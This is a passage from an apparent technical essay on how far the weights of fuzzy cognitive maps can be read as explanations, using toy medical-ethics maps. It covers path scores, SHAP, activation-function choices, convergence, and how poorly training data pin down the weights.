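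A more ambitious approach measures effects along whole paths between two concepts. *Advancing Explainable AI with Causal Analysis in Large-Scale Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Tyrovolas, Kallimanis and Stylios, 2024) uses rules from Kosko's original work, under which the effect along a path equals the weight of its weakest link and the total effect is the largest of these. The paper's algorithm sorts the links by weight, from highest to lowest, and searches for the first link that, together with those before it, connects the two concepts. That link's weight is the total effect. On random, fully connected maps of 13 concepts, the algorithm took 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 6,822 seconds for an exhaustive search through the paths. On maps of 1,000 concepts, it took about 635 seconds.

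These tests measured speed, not whether the score predicts how the output changes when a concept changes. The toy map shows why it may not. The smallest weight is 0.4 on the direct route from capacity to R and -0.7 on the indirect route. The "total causal effect" is the larger of these, 0.4, which is the direct weight again. It is the same for the logistic function and for tanh, although capacity has opposite effects in the two models, and it would still be 0.4 if the link from A to R were -1. The rule also gives a path with two links of -0.5 an effect of -0.5, although a rise at the start of that path raises the concept at its end. Kosko's early work avoided this last problem by adding an opposite for each concept, such as "instability" for "stability", so that every link could be positive, but the formula in the 2024 article uses signed weights directly.

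*On the interpretability of fuzzy cognitive maps* instead computes importance from runs of the map. It uses SHAP, a widely used technique for dividing a model's output among its inputs, which approximates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. As *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) explains, the Shapley value of an input is a weighted average of the difference it makes to the model's output when added to each possible subset of the other inputs. The values for one case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output.

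For an FCM, *On the interpretability of fuzzy cognitive maps* treats the starting activations as the inputs and the states the map passes through as it runs as the outputs. When capacity is the toy map's only input and half of the patients have it, the score for a capable patient is +0.033 under the logistic function and -0.032 under tanh. Both signs are correct, a result the path score could not produce.

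The method also works on maps that never settle or that always end in the same state, and the article demonstrates it on real-world case studies. In an audit, if the decision depends only on the final state and that state is the same for every patient, then no concept affected the decision, even if the concepts have large scores for earlier rounds.

A Shapley value is also an average, so it can hide what an auditor is looking for. For example, when we compare a capable patient who has a written directive with a patient who has neither capacity nor a directive, capacity changes R by -0.065 if it is added before the directive and by +0.231 if it is added after. The Shapley value is the mean of the two, +0.083, which matches neither case. It also does not show the route by which capacity affects R, so a modeller who disagrees with the +0.083 cannot tell from it which link to change. The usual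 ways of computing SHAP treat inputs as independent even when they are correlated, as age and capacity are, so they may run the model on unrealistic cases such as a fully capable infant.

### Testing explanations against known causes

Tyrovolas, Liang and Stylios (2023), in *Information flow-based fuzzy cognitive maps with enhanced interpretability*, complain that the literature mostly treats FCMs as interpretable because their concepts and weights are clear, without demonstrating that the maps explain anything well. They ran a test on 10,000 synthetic records of a factory machine. Each record included whether the machine failed and the cause of any failure, such as a worn tool or the wrong power. The models learned to detect failures without being given the causes. For each failure a model detected, the researchers took the input concept with the largest final activation as the model's explanation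 and checked whether that concept was a real cause.

| Model | Accuracy in detecting failures | Explanations that name a right input |
|---|---|---|
| Their map, with 9 trained links | 82% | 87% |
| The same design with all links | 85% | 77% |
| Long-Term Cognitive Network | 95% | 74% |
| FCMBinaryClassifier | 94% | 39% |

Three other models scored between 50% and 84% on explanations, and the researchers could not compute a score for an eighth model because all its input concepts ended at 0.5. All eight had named concepts and weighted links, so these features alone were not enough to produce good explanations. Restricting the links to those supported by a causal analysis of the data seems to have helped, though the evidence comes from one synthetic dataset.

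The test measures whether an explanation names the actual cause of a fault, which is slightly different from whether it is faithful to the model. A model might detect a worn tool through another variable that correlates with wear. A faithful explanation would name that variable and fail the test. Conversely, a concept with a high final activation but no path to the output would still pass if it was the cause of the fault. To test faithfulness, the researchers would have had to change the named input and see whether the model's verdict changed.

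A later master's thesis by Benito comes closer to that. It proposes an explanation method that follows the dynamics of FCM classifiers, and evaluates it by removing the features it ranks as important and retraining the model. The method did better than SHAP on this test. But because retraining produces a different model, the test mainly shows that the method found informative features, and shows less about how the original model used them.

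*Backpropagation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Quasi-Nonlinear Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026) presents a method that searches for the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the outcome. The method uses exact gradients, which multiply weights and slopes in the same way as the path rule above, and it outperformed eight general-purpose methods on standard measures of quality. It answers patients and doctors who ask what would have had to be different. But a search that relies on gradients alone can get stuck. In the tanh toy map, raising R from -0.065 to 0 requires setting capacity (C) to 0, but the gradient at C = 1 points towards more capacity, which the scale does not allow.

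### When a weight can be read on its own

The reversals above require competing routes, which many maps don't have. If the direct link is the only route from a concept to the output, its sign gives the direction of the influence in every case, provided the activation function never decreases. The same is true if there are several routes, including any that go around loops, and all have the same sign. An auditor can check this from the signs alone. The strength of the influence still depends on the slope of the activation function at the output, so a weight of 0.6 need not have twice the effect of a weight of 0.3.

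Another proposed condition is near-linearity. Nápoles and colleagues describe a method by Koutsellis et al. that chooses the slope of the curve so that all activations stay in a nearly straight part. The slope at each activation then barely changes from case to case, so one table of total influences is valid for all patients. This helps an auditor, but the entries in the table are still sums over paths. If the toy map used a straight line with slope 1, the total influence of capacity on R would be 0.4 - 0.56 = -0.16 for every patient, and the direct link would still have the opposite sign.

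What makes a single weight readable, then, is that the indirect routes are weak. For the plain logistic function, the path formula yields a rule for checking this. Let B be the largest weight on any link that leaves the clamped input, ignoring signs. Let S be the sum of the weights that enter the output from all other concepts, and K the largest sum of weights that enters any concept, again ignoring signs. If K is below 4, all the indirect routes together, with their loops, contribute at most

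B × S / (4 - K)

on the scale on which the direct link contributes its own weight. If the direct weight is larger than this, its sign is the sign of the total influence in every case. For the toy map the bound is 0.8 × 0.7 / (4 - 1.1) = 0.19. The direct weight is 0.4, so an auditor who knew that the curve was logistic could have trusted its sign without running anything. In a fully connected map of 20 concepts with weights of 0.5 or -0.5, K is 9.5 and the rule offers no assurance.

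A map that is readable in this way responds weakly, because the gentle slopes that suppress indirect routes also weaken direct ones. In the logistic toy map, the complete loss of capacity moves the recommendation by only 0.066. Someone who trains a map to separate cases sharply therefore has reason to choose a steeper curve or larger weights, and either can break the condition.

Some newer maps avoid part of this problem by mixing each concept's starting value back in at every round. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* recommends this "quasi-nonlinear" rule, in which a coefficient between 0 and 1 multiplies the output of the activation function. The coefficient applies once for every link on a route, which favours direct links. With a coefficient of 0.5, a direct link counts for a half and a two-link route for a quarter. However, the map that gave the best explanations in the machine test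 combines this rule with a rescaled activation function, which divides each concept's sum by the square root of the total of all the squared sums. If two concepts have sums of 0.3 and 0.4, their rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.8. If the second sum drops to 0, the first concept's value jumps to 1, although none of its own inputs have changed. This can happen even when there is no link between the two concepts, so a missing link does not show that one concept has no influence on another.

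For maps drawn by people, a rough reading may sometimes be enough. After Osoba and Kosko simplified the weights in their map of the United States and China, the same factors remained associated with peace, among them nuclear weapons and economic dependence. But the share of scenarios that ended peacefully fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, so at least one scenario in 22 got a different verdict. That is acceptable to someone who wants to know what generally leads to peace. In a clinic, though, each verdict concerns a patient, and an auditor would want to know which ones changed. METHAD has only 54 links, so someone with the weights and the curve could find out in minutes which links pass the test above.

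## Can the same weights give different decisions, or ignore the case altogether?

An auditor could not reproduce METHAD's advice from its 54 weights and the general shape of its curve alone. The auditor would also need to know how steep the curve is, whether a concept's own previous value enters its sum, how many rounds the program runs, and what it does with concepts that have no incoming links. The drawing shows none of these settings, and each can change the result.

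### One drawing, several decisions

The toy map of the patient who refuses treatment is small enough to try some of them on. The number λ sets the slope of the logistic curve, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-λx)), and was 1 in the earlier calculations. Every row below uses the logistic curve and the weights +0.8, +0.4 and -0.7. A recommendation (R) of 0.5 or more counts as approval of the treatment, as in METHAD.

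| How the program runs the map | R with capacity | R without capacity | Patients it would treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity clamped, λ = 1, run until it settles | 0.479 | 0.413 | Neither |
| The same, with λ = 5 | 0.192 | 0.148 | Neither |
| The same, stopped after one round | 0.599 | 0.500 | Both |
| The same, but A and R also add their own previous values | 0.603 | 0.513 | Both |
| Capacity not clamped | 0.445 | 0.445 | Neither |

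According to *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022), programs usually stop when the output concepts change by less than a user-set threshold or after a maximum number of rounds. A maximum of one round would be unusual, but a low maximum can also stop a slow map before its outputs settle.

The fourth row uses a common variant of the update rule, in which a concept's new value also depends on its last one. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* lists recent applications of this variant to mine blasting, supply chains and dishwashers, and finds in simulations that it raises activations. Here it raises R above 0.5, so the map approves treating a capable patient who has refused.

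The position of the curve also affects the decision. The two-link graph of medical benefit and the patient's wish, with +0.6 on the benefit link, approved an unwanted treatment with an output of 0.62 when the middle of its curve was at 0.5. The designer can correct this fault without changing any weight by moving the middle to 0.65. The output then drops to 0.44 and the patient's refusal stands, while the decisions in the other two cases stay the same.

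### Maps that cycle and maps that saturate

Nápoles and colleagues used a food chain to show how much the choice of activation function can change a simulation. In their map, prey helps predators, predators reduce prey, and grass helps prey. They set all three concepts to 0.5 and ran the map for 20 rounds. The activations settled with the logistic function but kept cycling with the hyperbolic tangent, which also reversed the effect of capacity in the toy map.

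Nápoles and colleagues warn against choosing the logistic version for its stability, because it reaches the same fixed point from every starting state, and a map that cycles may describe the real system better. Their argument is reasonable for ecology but less helpful for a decision, because a cycling output has no final value and the advice depends on the round in which the program happens to stop. They also ran a published map of the car industry, which cycled under the hyperbolic tangent and settled under two versions of a function they designed.

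Both standard curves also saturate, becoming nearly flat for large inputs. The logistic function with λ = 1 turns a sum of 4 into 0.982 and a sum of 6 into 0.998, so increasing the input by half makes almost no difference. To measure this effect, Nápoles and colleagues took a map about the size of their seven-concept case studies, set every weight to -1, and then changed the weights to +1 one at a time. With the hyperbolic tangent, the overall size of the final activations stayed at its maximum until they had reversed about 15 links, roughly a third of the 42 in a seven-concept map. Individual concepts may have changed sign before then, since the test measured only overall size. Still, a reader who sees a weight of -1 would expect reversing it to have some effect.

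### When every patient ends in the same state

The last row of the table has a different problem. Without clamping, capacity becomes 0.5 after one round, and the rest of the map then works with a patient who does not exist. R goes through these values:

| Round | R, patient who had capacity | R, patient who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.463 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 0.445 |

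After one round, capacity favours treatment, after two it counts against treatment, and from the third round on it makes no difference. In any map without loops, whatever its slope, the starting state stops affecting the output after enough rounds. The concepts at the beginning of each path reach a fixed value first, then the concepts they feed, and so on to the output.

Loops can preserve a starting state, but only if they are strong enough. Harmati, Hatwágner and Kóczy (2021), in *Global stability of fuzzy cognitive maps*, give a condition under which a logistic map ends in the same state from every start:

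‖W‖_F < 4/λ

The left-hand side is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squares of the weights. The earlier condition for λ = 1 required it to be below 4. If two patients' starting activations are a distance d apart, their weighted sums are at most ‖W‖_F × d apart. The logistic curve is never steeper than λ/4, so after one round the two sets of activations are at most ‖W‖_F × λ/4 × d apart. The condition makes ‖W‖_F × λ/4 less than 1, so the distance shrinks by at least that factor every round and approaches zero.

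With λ = 1, any map with at most 15 links is below the limit if no weight is larger than 1 in size, because the square root of 15 is 3.87. A map with METHAD's 54 links would be below it if the root mean square of its weights (a kind of average size) were less than 0.54.

Maps above the limit may still reach the same end state from every starting state. For one map of five concepts in the article by Harmati and colleagues, the condition guarantees a single end state only up to a slope of 1.35, but in numerical experiments the map had a single end state up to a slope of about 3.67.

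A two-concept map shows what a higher slope does. Suppose the only links run between "respect the refusal" (A) and "recommend treatment" (R), with a weight of -1 in each direction.

| Starting state | End state with λ = 1 | End state with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, R = 0 | Both 0.401 | A = 0.480, R = 0.008 |
| A = 0, R = 1 | Both 0.401 | A = 0.008, R = 0.480 |
| A = 0, R = 0 | Both 0.401 | Both jump between 0.480 and 0.008 forever |

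With the gentle curve, the map favours neither side in every case, but with the steep one it favours whichever side starts with a clear lead. Some classifiers depend on the steep curve's sensitivity to the starting state. *Classification and Feature Transformation with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021) explains that their designers assign each class to a different fixed point and let the starting state determine which one the map reaches, which requires a larger λ.

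Most maps are more complicated than this, and *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* tested how common the problem is. The reviewers generated 10,000 random maps with 2 to 20 concepts, between a tenth and all of the possible links, and weights drawn uniformly from -1 to 1. They ran each map from 100 random starting states for up to 50 rounds, using slopes (λ) from 1 to 5 and two update rules. At λ = 1, which they describe as the default in FCM research, each map ended in the same state from all 100 starts under both rules.

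This is unsurprising for the sparser maps. The average square of such a random weight is 1/3, so a map with fewer than about 48 links will usually satisfy the condition of Harmati and colleagues. In the simulation, dense maps with up to 380 links behaved the same way. Larger slopes helped only partly. Maps with fewer than ten concepts and up to half of the possible links were still at risk under the simplest rule, and steep curves pushed the activations towards 0 and 1, so the concepts acted almost like switches.

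The review also examined a published map of Europe's freshwater resources, with nine concepts and 17 links. Within five rounds, the range of values each concept could have across all starting states had shrunk to less than 0.0001, so a modeller would get almost the same result whether the starting state was a drought or a flood.

This result comes from random weights rather than trained ones, and it does not hold for all maps at λ = 1, so an auditor has to test the map in question. Harmati and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find counterexamples to an earlier theorem by other researchers. One is a map of eight concepts that has three different fixed points at a slope of only 0.7, and another has seven concepts and cycles at 0.8. In both maps all the weights are large and equal in size, and their signs form a regular pattern that random drawing would hardly ever produce. Nápoles,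 Bello and Vanhoof report in *How to improve the convergence on sigmoid Fuzzy Cognitive Maps?* that complex logistic maps from experts or learning algorithms often cycle or behave chaotically.

### An example from medicine

The problem also appears in *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis* (Zakaria, 2026), which proposes maps whose weights doctors can correct. Its example has three concepts. High blood pressure raises chest pain (+0.3) and heart disease (+0.4), and chest pain raises heart disease (+0.6). A patient starts with 0.8 for blood pressure and 0.6 for chest pain. The map uses a logistic curve with λ = 1 and doesn't hold the inputs fixed, so after one round blood pressure has dropped to 0.50, and heart disease is at 0.66.

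A doctor then decides that chest pain should count for more, and the program raises its weight from 0.60 to 0.66. Zakaria reports that the next round raises heart disease to 0.69. But with these weights and activations, the sum is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.66 = 0.57, which gives an activation of 0.64. The diagnosis becomes weaker, even though the doctor strengthened a link that supports it, because the patient's high blood pressure is no longer in the calculation.

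If the program keeps running, the value for heart disease settles at 0.635 for every patient, including one with normal blood pressure and no pain. In the example, any value of 0.60 or more counts as a positive diagnosis, so every patient is diagnosed with heart disease. Zakaria offers this as an illustration, not as medical evidence, and a working system could hold the inputs fixed or stop early. But all three links would look sensible to a cardiologist, and the article recommends the method because clinicians can inspect and correct the links.

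### Holding the facts in place

Clamping solves this problem. In the formula for a fixed point, a = f(aW + u), the outside inputs u differ from patient to patient, so each patient can have a different fixed point, as in the clamped toy map. We can therefore infer little from the simulation with 10,000 maps about a map that holds the facts of the case constant. METHAD must preserve those facts somehow, since its outputs differ between patients.

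In a clamped map, having only one fixed point per case is an advantage, because the result then depends only on the facts of the case and not on the starting values the programmer chose for the other concepts. Knight et al. wanted a unique fixed point for their map of industry in the Humber region of England, which had 16 concepts and 27 links, because they ranked the concepts by final activation and needed a unique ranking. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* says that people must avoid unique fixed points at all costs. This is right for maps in which the case enters only as a starting state, but goes too far for clamped maps.

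Readers can't tell from a drawing which kind of map they have. Concepción, Nápoles and colleagues (2025) mention in *Estimating the Limit State Space of Quasi-Nonlinear Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* that concepts without incoming links stay unchanged in some implementations and become inactive in others. If the program for the toy map made capacity inactive, every patient would get 0.413, the result for someone without capacity.

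Nápoles and colleagues recommend giving each such concept a link to itself with a weight of 1, so that it keeps its value. This works with a straight-line function, but with the logistic function the same link moves capacity to 0.659 for every patient, because that is the only number for which f(x) = x.

A clamped map can also give the same decision in every case even though its output varies. In the toy map, R lies between 0.413 and 0.479 for any capacity between 0 and 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the map rejects treatment for everybody.

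### Mixing the starting state back in

The quasi-nonlinear rule, which favours direct links, also keeps the starting state in the calculation:

a_i(t+1) = φ × f( Σ_j a_j(t) · w_ji ) + (1 - φ) × a_i(0)

When the coefficient φ (phi) is 1, this is the ordinary rule, and when φ is 0, the map returns the starting values unchanged and the weights have no effect. For any φ below 1, two different starting states can never lead to the same fixed point, because solving the rule at a fixed point a gives exactly one starting state: a(0) = (a - φ f(aW))/(1 - φ).

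With φ = 0.5 and no clamping, the toy map gives R = 0.259 for the patient with capacity and 0.238 for the patient without it, so it now distinguishes between them. But R's starting value also stays in the calculation. If the programmer starts R at 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps to represent an open question, the results for the same two patients are 0.509 and 0.488. The map then approves treatment for the patient who is capable of refusing it and rejects it for the other.

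The guarantee also applies to the activations of all the concepts together, so two patients with different facts can still get the same output value. The map may also cycle instead of settling. A reader of a quasi-nonlinear map therefore needs φ and all the starting values, including those of concepts that do not describe the patient.

Increasing φ can also make a map less flexible. Concepción and colleagues prove that the range of values a map can reach shrinks or stays the same as φ increases. They tested this on published maps of crime, public health and car sales, with 1,000 random starting states for each. At φ = 1, each concept they plotted ended at a single value regardless of the starting state. A lower φ gives a wider range, but part of that range comes from copying the starting values rather than from the links shown in the drawing.

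### Working with changes

Nápoles and colleagues make the update rule match the usual reading of a weight by treating activations as changes and replacing the activation function. Their function divides a concept's sum by the total size of its incoming weights, raises the result to a power β that experts choose, and keeps the sign. A second formula adds up the changes to track the amount of each thing, such as the number of predators.

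In the toy map with β = 1, a full gain in capacity changes A by 0.8/0.8 = 1 and R by (0.4 - 0.7)/1.1 = -0.27. Capacity now counts against treatment, unlike in the logistic map. When a concept has only one incoming link, dividing by the total weight cancels the size of that link's weight and leaves only its sign, so +0.1 would have given the same result as +0.8.

The method avoids saturation when β is 0.8 or 1, but its end state does not always reflect the starting state. Nápoles and colleagues ran a random map from 20 starting states and found that the end states were nearly identical when β was 1 or more. They have not yet proved when this happens in general.

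If the gain in capacity lasts, the outcome also depends on the number of rounds, because R's total falls by a further step in each one. Nápoles and colleagues ask experts to decide how much time one round represents. An ecologist can answer that a round is a month, but it is much harder to say how many rounds a patient's refusal should last.

### What no choice of weights can produce

A family of models is a universal approximator if, for any continuous relation between inputs and outputs, some model in the family matches it as closely as desired. Many ordinary neural networks have this property. Concepcion, Napoles Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Are Not Universal Approximators*, proved that classic FCMs lack it for any bounded, increasing activation function. For some problems, a map never produces activation values in certain large regions.

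The proof builds on *Unveiling the Dynamic Behavior of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021), which showed that the range of possible states shrinks in every round. Even a single link in the toy map restricts its output. Capacity is between 0 and 1 and feeds into A with a weight of +0.8, so A always settles between 0.500 and 0.690. If the ethicists want 0.9 for a clear refusal and 0.1 for a patient who cannot understand the choice, the map cannot give either answer. Changing the weight doesn't solve this, because A is 0.5 when capacity is 0, whatever the weight is.

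This limit alone is no reason to distrust such a map. A linear model is not a universal approximator either, and its limits make it easier to understand. The difficulty arises in training, because an algorithm that must match labels the map cannot reach will still return the weights with the smallest error. Those weights partly reflect which values the curve cannot produce. An ethicist who finds a surprisingly large weight on capacity might take it for a moral judgement, when training increased it only to widen A's range.

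The same researchers built two classifiers that use the quasi-nonlinear rule and add a layer to turn activations into decisions. These classifiers did significantly better than the classic kind on real datasets. The improvement therefore comes at least partly from components outside the graph of concepts and weights, and an explanation of the classifiers' decisions has to cover those components too.

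## Can the training data settle what the weights are?

A trained graph might have a weight of 0.6 on the link from autonomy to the recommendation. We can safely conclude that the ethicists who labeled the training cases gave autonomy about that much importance only if a very different weight would have fitted their labels worse. Statisticians call weights identifiable when the data single out one set of them. In fuzzy cognitive maps, many different sets often fit the data equally well, and a few small examples can show why.

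### Two considerations that always agree

The two-link graph from the discussion of METHAD computes its output as f(5 × (s - 0.5)), where s is the weighted sum of medical benefit and the patient's wish. Patients usually want treatments that help them, so suppose that in every training case the two inputs have the same value, x. With w_b as the weight on benefit and w_w as the weight on the wish,

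s = w_b · x + w_w · x = (w_b + w_w) · x

Only the sum of the weights affects the output. If a sum of 1 fits the labels, every row of this table fits them equally well.

| Weights on benefit and wish | Useful and wanted | Useless and unwanted | Useful but refused | Useless but wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 2 and -1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

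The graphs give different results the first time a patient refuses treatment. In one, the refusal has no effect. In another, the decision follows the refusal, and in the third, the refusal strengthens the decision to treat. The weight of 2 is outside the usual range for an FCM, but if the labels called for a sum of 0.5, the weights 1 and -0.5 would be within the range and have the same fault. More training cases of the same kind, however many, don't help settle the weights.

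Real considerations rarely agree perfectly, but a strong correlation between them still makes their individual weights hard to estimate. In a linear regression with two equally variable inputs whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 - r²) times what it would be without the correlation. At r = 0.95, that is about ten times. The sum of the two weights is still well determined, but their difference, which decides the outcome when the two considerations conflict, has 39 times the variance of the sum.

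### Hidden concepts can change sign

METHAD's training cases had a label for the output but none for the intermediate concepts, such as autonomy. The sign of an unlabeled concept can be arbitrary.

Suppose capacity feeds "respect the refusal" with a weight of +0.8, which feeds "recommend treatment" with a weight of -0.7, and the activation function is the hyperbolic tangent. For a patient with capacity, the middle concept has an activation of tanh(0.8) = 0.664, so it adds -0.7 × 0.664 = -0.465 to the sum for treatment. If both signs are reversed, the middle concept becomes tanh(-0.8) = -0.664 and adds +0.7 × (-0.664) = -0.465. Because tanh(-x) = -tanh(x), the two contributions are equal for every input and in every round, provided the middle concept starts at zero. The two graphs therefore give every patient the same advice, but someone reading the second would conclude, absurdly, that capacity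 weakens respect for a refusal and that respect for a refusal favours treatment.

A graph with three such concepts has eight versions that differ only in sign and cannot be distinguished by any number of labeled outputs. With the logistic function, reversing the signs also adds a constant to the next concept's sum, because f(-x) = 1 - f(x). This changes the output unless training can also shift the next concept's curve to cancel the constant.

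The training data constrain the strengths of the links around a hidden concept almost as loosely. The hyperbolic tangent is nearly a straight line close to zero, so a weight of 0.2 into the concept and 0.4 out of it has nearly the same effect as 0.4 in and 0.2 out. For an input of 1, the first pair contributes 0.079 and the second 0.076.

### Counting the equations

The best conditions for recovering weights are those in which someone records every concept in every round. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Learning of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps With Noisy Data*, use a neat trick for this situation. They apply the inverse of the activation function to both sides of the update rule, which gives

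f⁻¹(a_i(t+1)) = Σ_j a_j(t) · w_ji

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, so each recorded round gives one linear equation for the weights on the edges into concept i. There is one unknown weight for each concept that might influence concept i.

In the logistic toy map of the refusing patient, the first two rounds reveal both weights into treatment. The first gives the weight from capacity, w_CR = +0.4, because "respect the refusal" is still at zero. The second gives the weight from "respect the refusal", w_AR = -0.7. But an observer who sees only where the map settles has a single equation, -0.083 = w_CR + 0.690 × w_AR. The true weights satisfy it, and so do w_CR = -0.083 with w_AR = 0, and w_CR = 0 with w_AR = -0.12. Recording more rounds after the map settles would only repeat the equation.

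The largest map that Feng and colleagues tested had 200 concepts, and they trained it on ten sequences of ten rounds. This gives at most 100 equations for the 200 weights entering each concept, so if the weights had no limits, infinitely many solutions would exist even without noise. METHAD had 54 weights and about 46 training cases, with only the output labeled. Starting from any weights that fit those cases, one can move them slightly in at least eight independent directions without noticeably changing a fitted output, as long as no weight is at its limit.

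The slope of the curve, λ, adds another ambiguity. It multiplies the weighted sum, so doubling λ and halving every weight leaves the map's behaviour unchanged. Feng and colleagues had their program search for λ along with the weights. For a 40-concept map with the hyperbolic tangent and slightly noisy data, it returned 1.42 when the true value was 1. Shrinking all the true weights to compensate would produce an average weight error of about 0.06, and the error they measured was 0.063. The program seems to have found the relative sizes of the weights but not their scale. An auditor comparing a weight of 0.4 in one hospital's graph with a weight of 0.6 in another's would first have to check that both use the same slope.

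### Learned maps beside the true ones

FCM researchers can test this directly by inventing a map, generating data from it and checking whether a learning algorithm finds the original weights. Stach (2010), in *Learning and Aggregation of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, did so with random maps of 5 to 40 concepts. He gave a genetic algorithm one recorded run of each map, with every concept visible, and the algorithm searched for weights that predicted each round from the one before. He then measured the average difference between the learned and true weights, and the average difference between the two maps' activations when both ran from ten new starting states. He repeated each setup with five maps.

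The table shows the results for maps in which 20% of the possible links exist. For comparison, the last column gives the weight error of an empty map, with every weight set to zero, which can be calculated from how the maps were made.

| Concepts | Activation error on new runs | Weight error | Weight error if the algorithm is told the true density | Weight error of an empty map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
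| 5 | 0.017 | 0.32 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.40 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.151 | 0.43 | 0.122 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.171 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.10 |

In the smallest maps, the learned map imitates the true one almost perfectly on new starting states, with an error of 0.017, compared with about 0.37 for a random map. Yet its weights are three times as far from the true weights as those of an empty map. Guessing zero for every weight would therefore be more accurate than reading the learned weights, even though a map of zeros would be useless for simulation.

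Much of the error comes from learned links that do not exist in the original map. Stach also used a published map from mineral processing, with 13 concepts that affect how a slurry flows, which Banini and Bearman had produced in 1998 by averaging the maps of three experts. It has 39% of the possible links, but the maps that three algorithms learned from its data had between 92% and 95%. The algorithms did not favour weights of exactly zero over small positive and negative weights that could cancel out. *Learning of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Using Density Estimate* (Stach, Pedrycz and Kurgan, 2012) reports the same problem with automatically learned maps in general, and *Learning of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps With Varying Densities* (2016) still found most of them much denser than the maps experts draw.

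Feng and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with larger maps and noisy data. With the logistic function, a particle swarm (a search in which many candidate solutions move towards the best found so far) had an average activation error of 0.13 on new runs and an average weight error of 0.46. Their own method, which solves the linear equations above and prefers few links and a particular spread of weights, reduced these errors to 0.04 and 0.20. This is a large improvement, but a map with no links would have had a weight error of about 0.15.

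The weights can be recovered under good conditions. For a 20-concept map with the hyperbolic tangent and little noise, the same method had a weight error of only 0.013 and was almost always right about which links existed. The training data for this map were five runs of 100 rounds each. Concept values in maps with the hyperbolic tangent tend to keep changing, so later rounds probably added new equations instead of repeating old ones. A clinic's records, by contrast, have no sequence of rounds and no measured value for "autonomy", and there is no true map to compare the result with. Feng and colleagues report the weight error only for illustration, since the actual weights cannot be known in many real problems.

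### A weight that fits need not be a cause

Even a perfectly identified weight can mislead people who read it as a causal effect, which is how FCM weights are usually read. *Fuzzy Cognitive Modeling* (Nápoles, Salmeron and colleagues, 2020) lists a "causality fallacy" among the problems that hold FCMs back. An algorithm that minimizes prediction error keeps any weight that improves the prediction, even if the variable doesn't cause the outcome.

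The clearest examples are suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but help by removing noise from another input. Suppose a graph estimates how much pain a patient is in from the pain the patient reports and a measure of the patient's expressiveness. Reported pain is the real pain plus an amount that depends on expressiveness. Real pain and expressiveness are independent, and each is either 0 or 0.5.

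| Real pain | Expressiveness | Reported pain | Reported pain minus expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best weights are +1 on the report and -1 on expressiveness, and the data determine them uniquely because all four kinds of patient are included. Yet expressiveness has no connection with pain, averaging 0.25 both among patients in pain and among the others. An ethicist who saw the -1 might well conclude that the graph discriminates against expressive people and delete the link. The graph would then give a quiet patient in pain the same score as an expressive patient without pain, an unfairness the link had prevented.

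*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) describes this problem for brain recordings. An electrode that picks up only noise can get a large weight because subtracting its signal removes noise from another electrode's. The paper also shows how to convert a linear model's weights into a pattern that describes the data, by multiplying them by the covariances of the inputs and dividing by the variance of the output. In the pain example, the weights 1 and -1 become the pattern 1 and 0, with the 0 for expressiveness. Both pairs of numbers are correct. The weights describe how the model computes its estimate, which is what an auditor needs to know to explain the graph's decisions. The pattern describes which inputs vary with what the model estimates, so a reader who wants to learn about pain needs the pattern, though it shows an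 association and does not prove a cause.

### Other models have the same problem

In most of machine learning, different models can fit the same data about equally well, and FCMs are an unusually clear case. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and Breiman pointed out that many of the resulting linear models usually come within 1% of the lowest error but lead to different conclusions about which predictors matter. Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest.

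In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues showed why this matters after training. They retrained networks, changing only the random seed. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed much more on tests outside it, for example when networks that look for eye disease judged images from a type of camera missing from the training set. The refused treatment in the two-link graph is a similar test. The random seed could determine whether the patient's refusal counts, without changing the ordinary accuracy score.

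FCM researchers have been better at producing new search algorithms than at checking what those algorithms find. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* points out that the field has no standard tests for comparing them, and most of the training objectives it lists measure only prediction error or error combined with the number of links. Some also reward large weights. One improves when more weights exceed 0.5 in size, so a link between two values in the resulting map may be strong because the training procedure favored large weights.

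### Restricting the weights in advance

Modellers have several ways to reduce the number of solutions, and the two-link graph is a convenient place to try them.

Designers can fix the sign of each link before training. This removes the reversed versions of a hidden concept, because "capacity strengthens respect for the refusal" is then true by construction. It also rules out the weight pair 2 and -1, but it still allows 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and every pair between them. The output for a useful but refused treatment can still be anything from 0.08 to 0.92. Fixing signs can also do harm. In the pain example, an expert who insisted that expressiveness must not count against a patient would force its weight up to zero. The best remaining graph could not then distinguish a quiet patient in pain from an expressive patient without pain. Nor can anyone cite signs fixed in advance as evidence that the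 graph has learned sound ethics.

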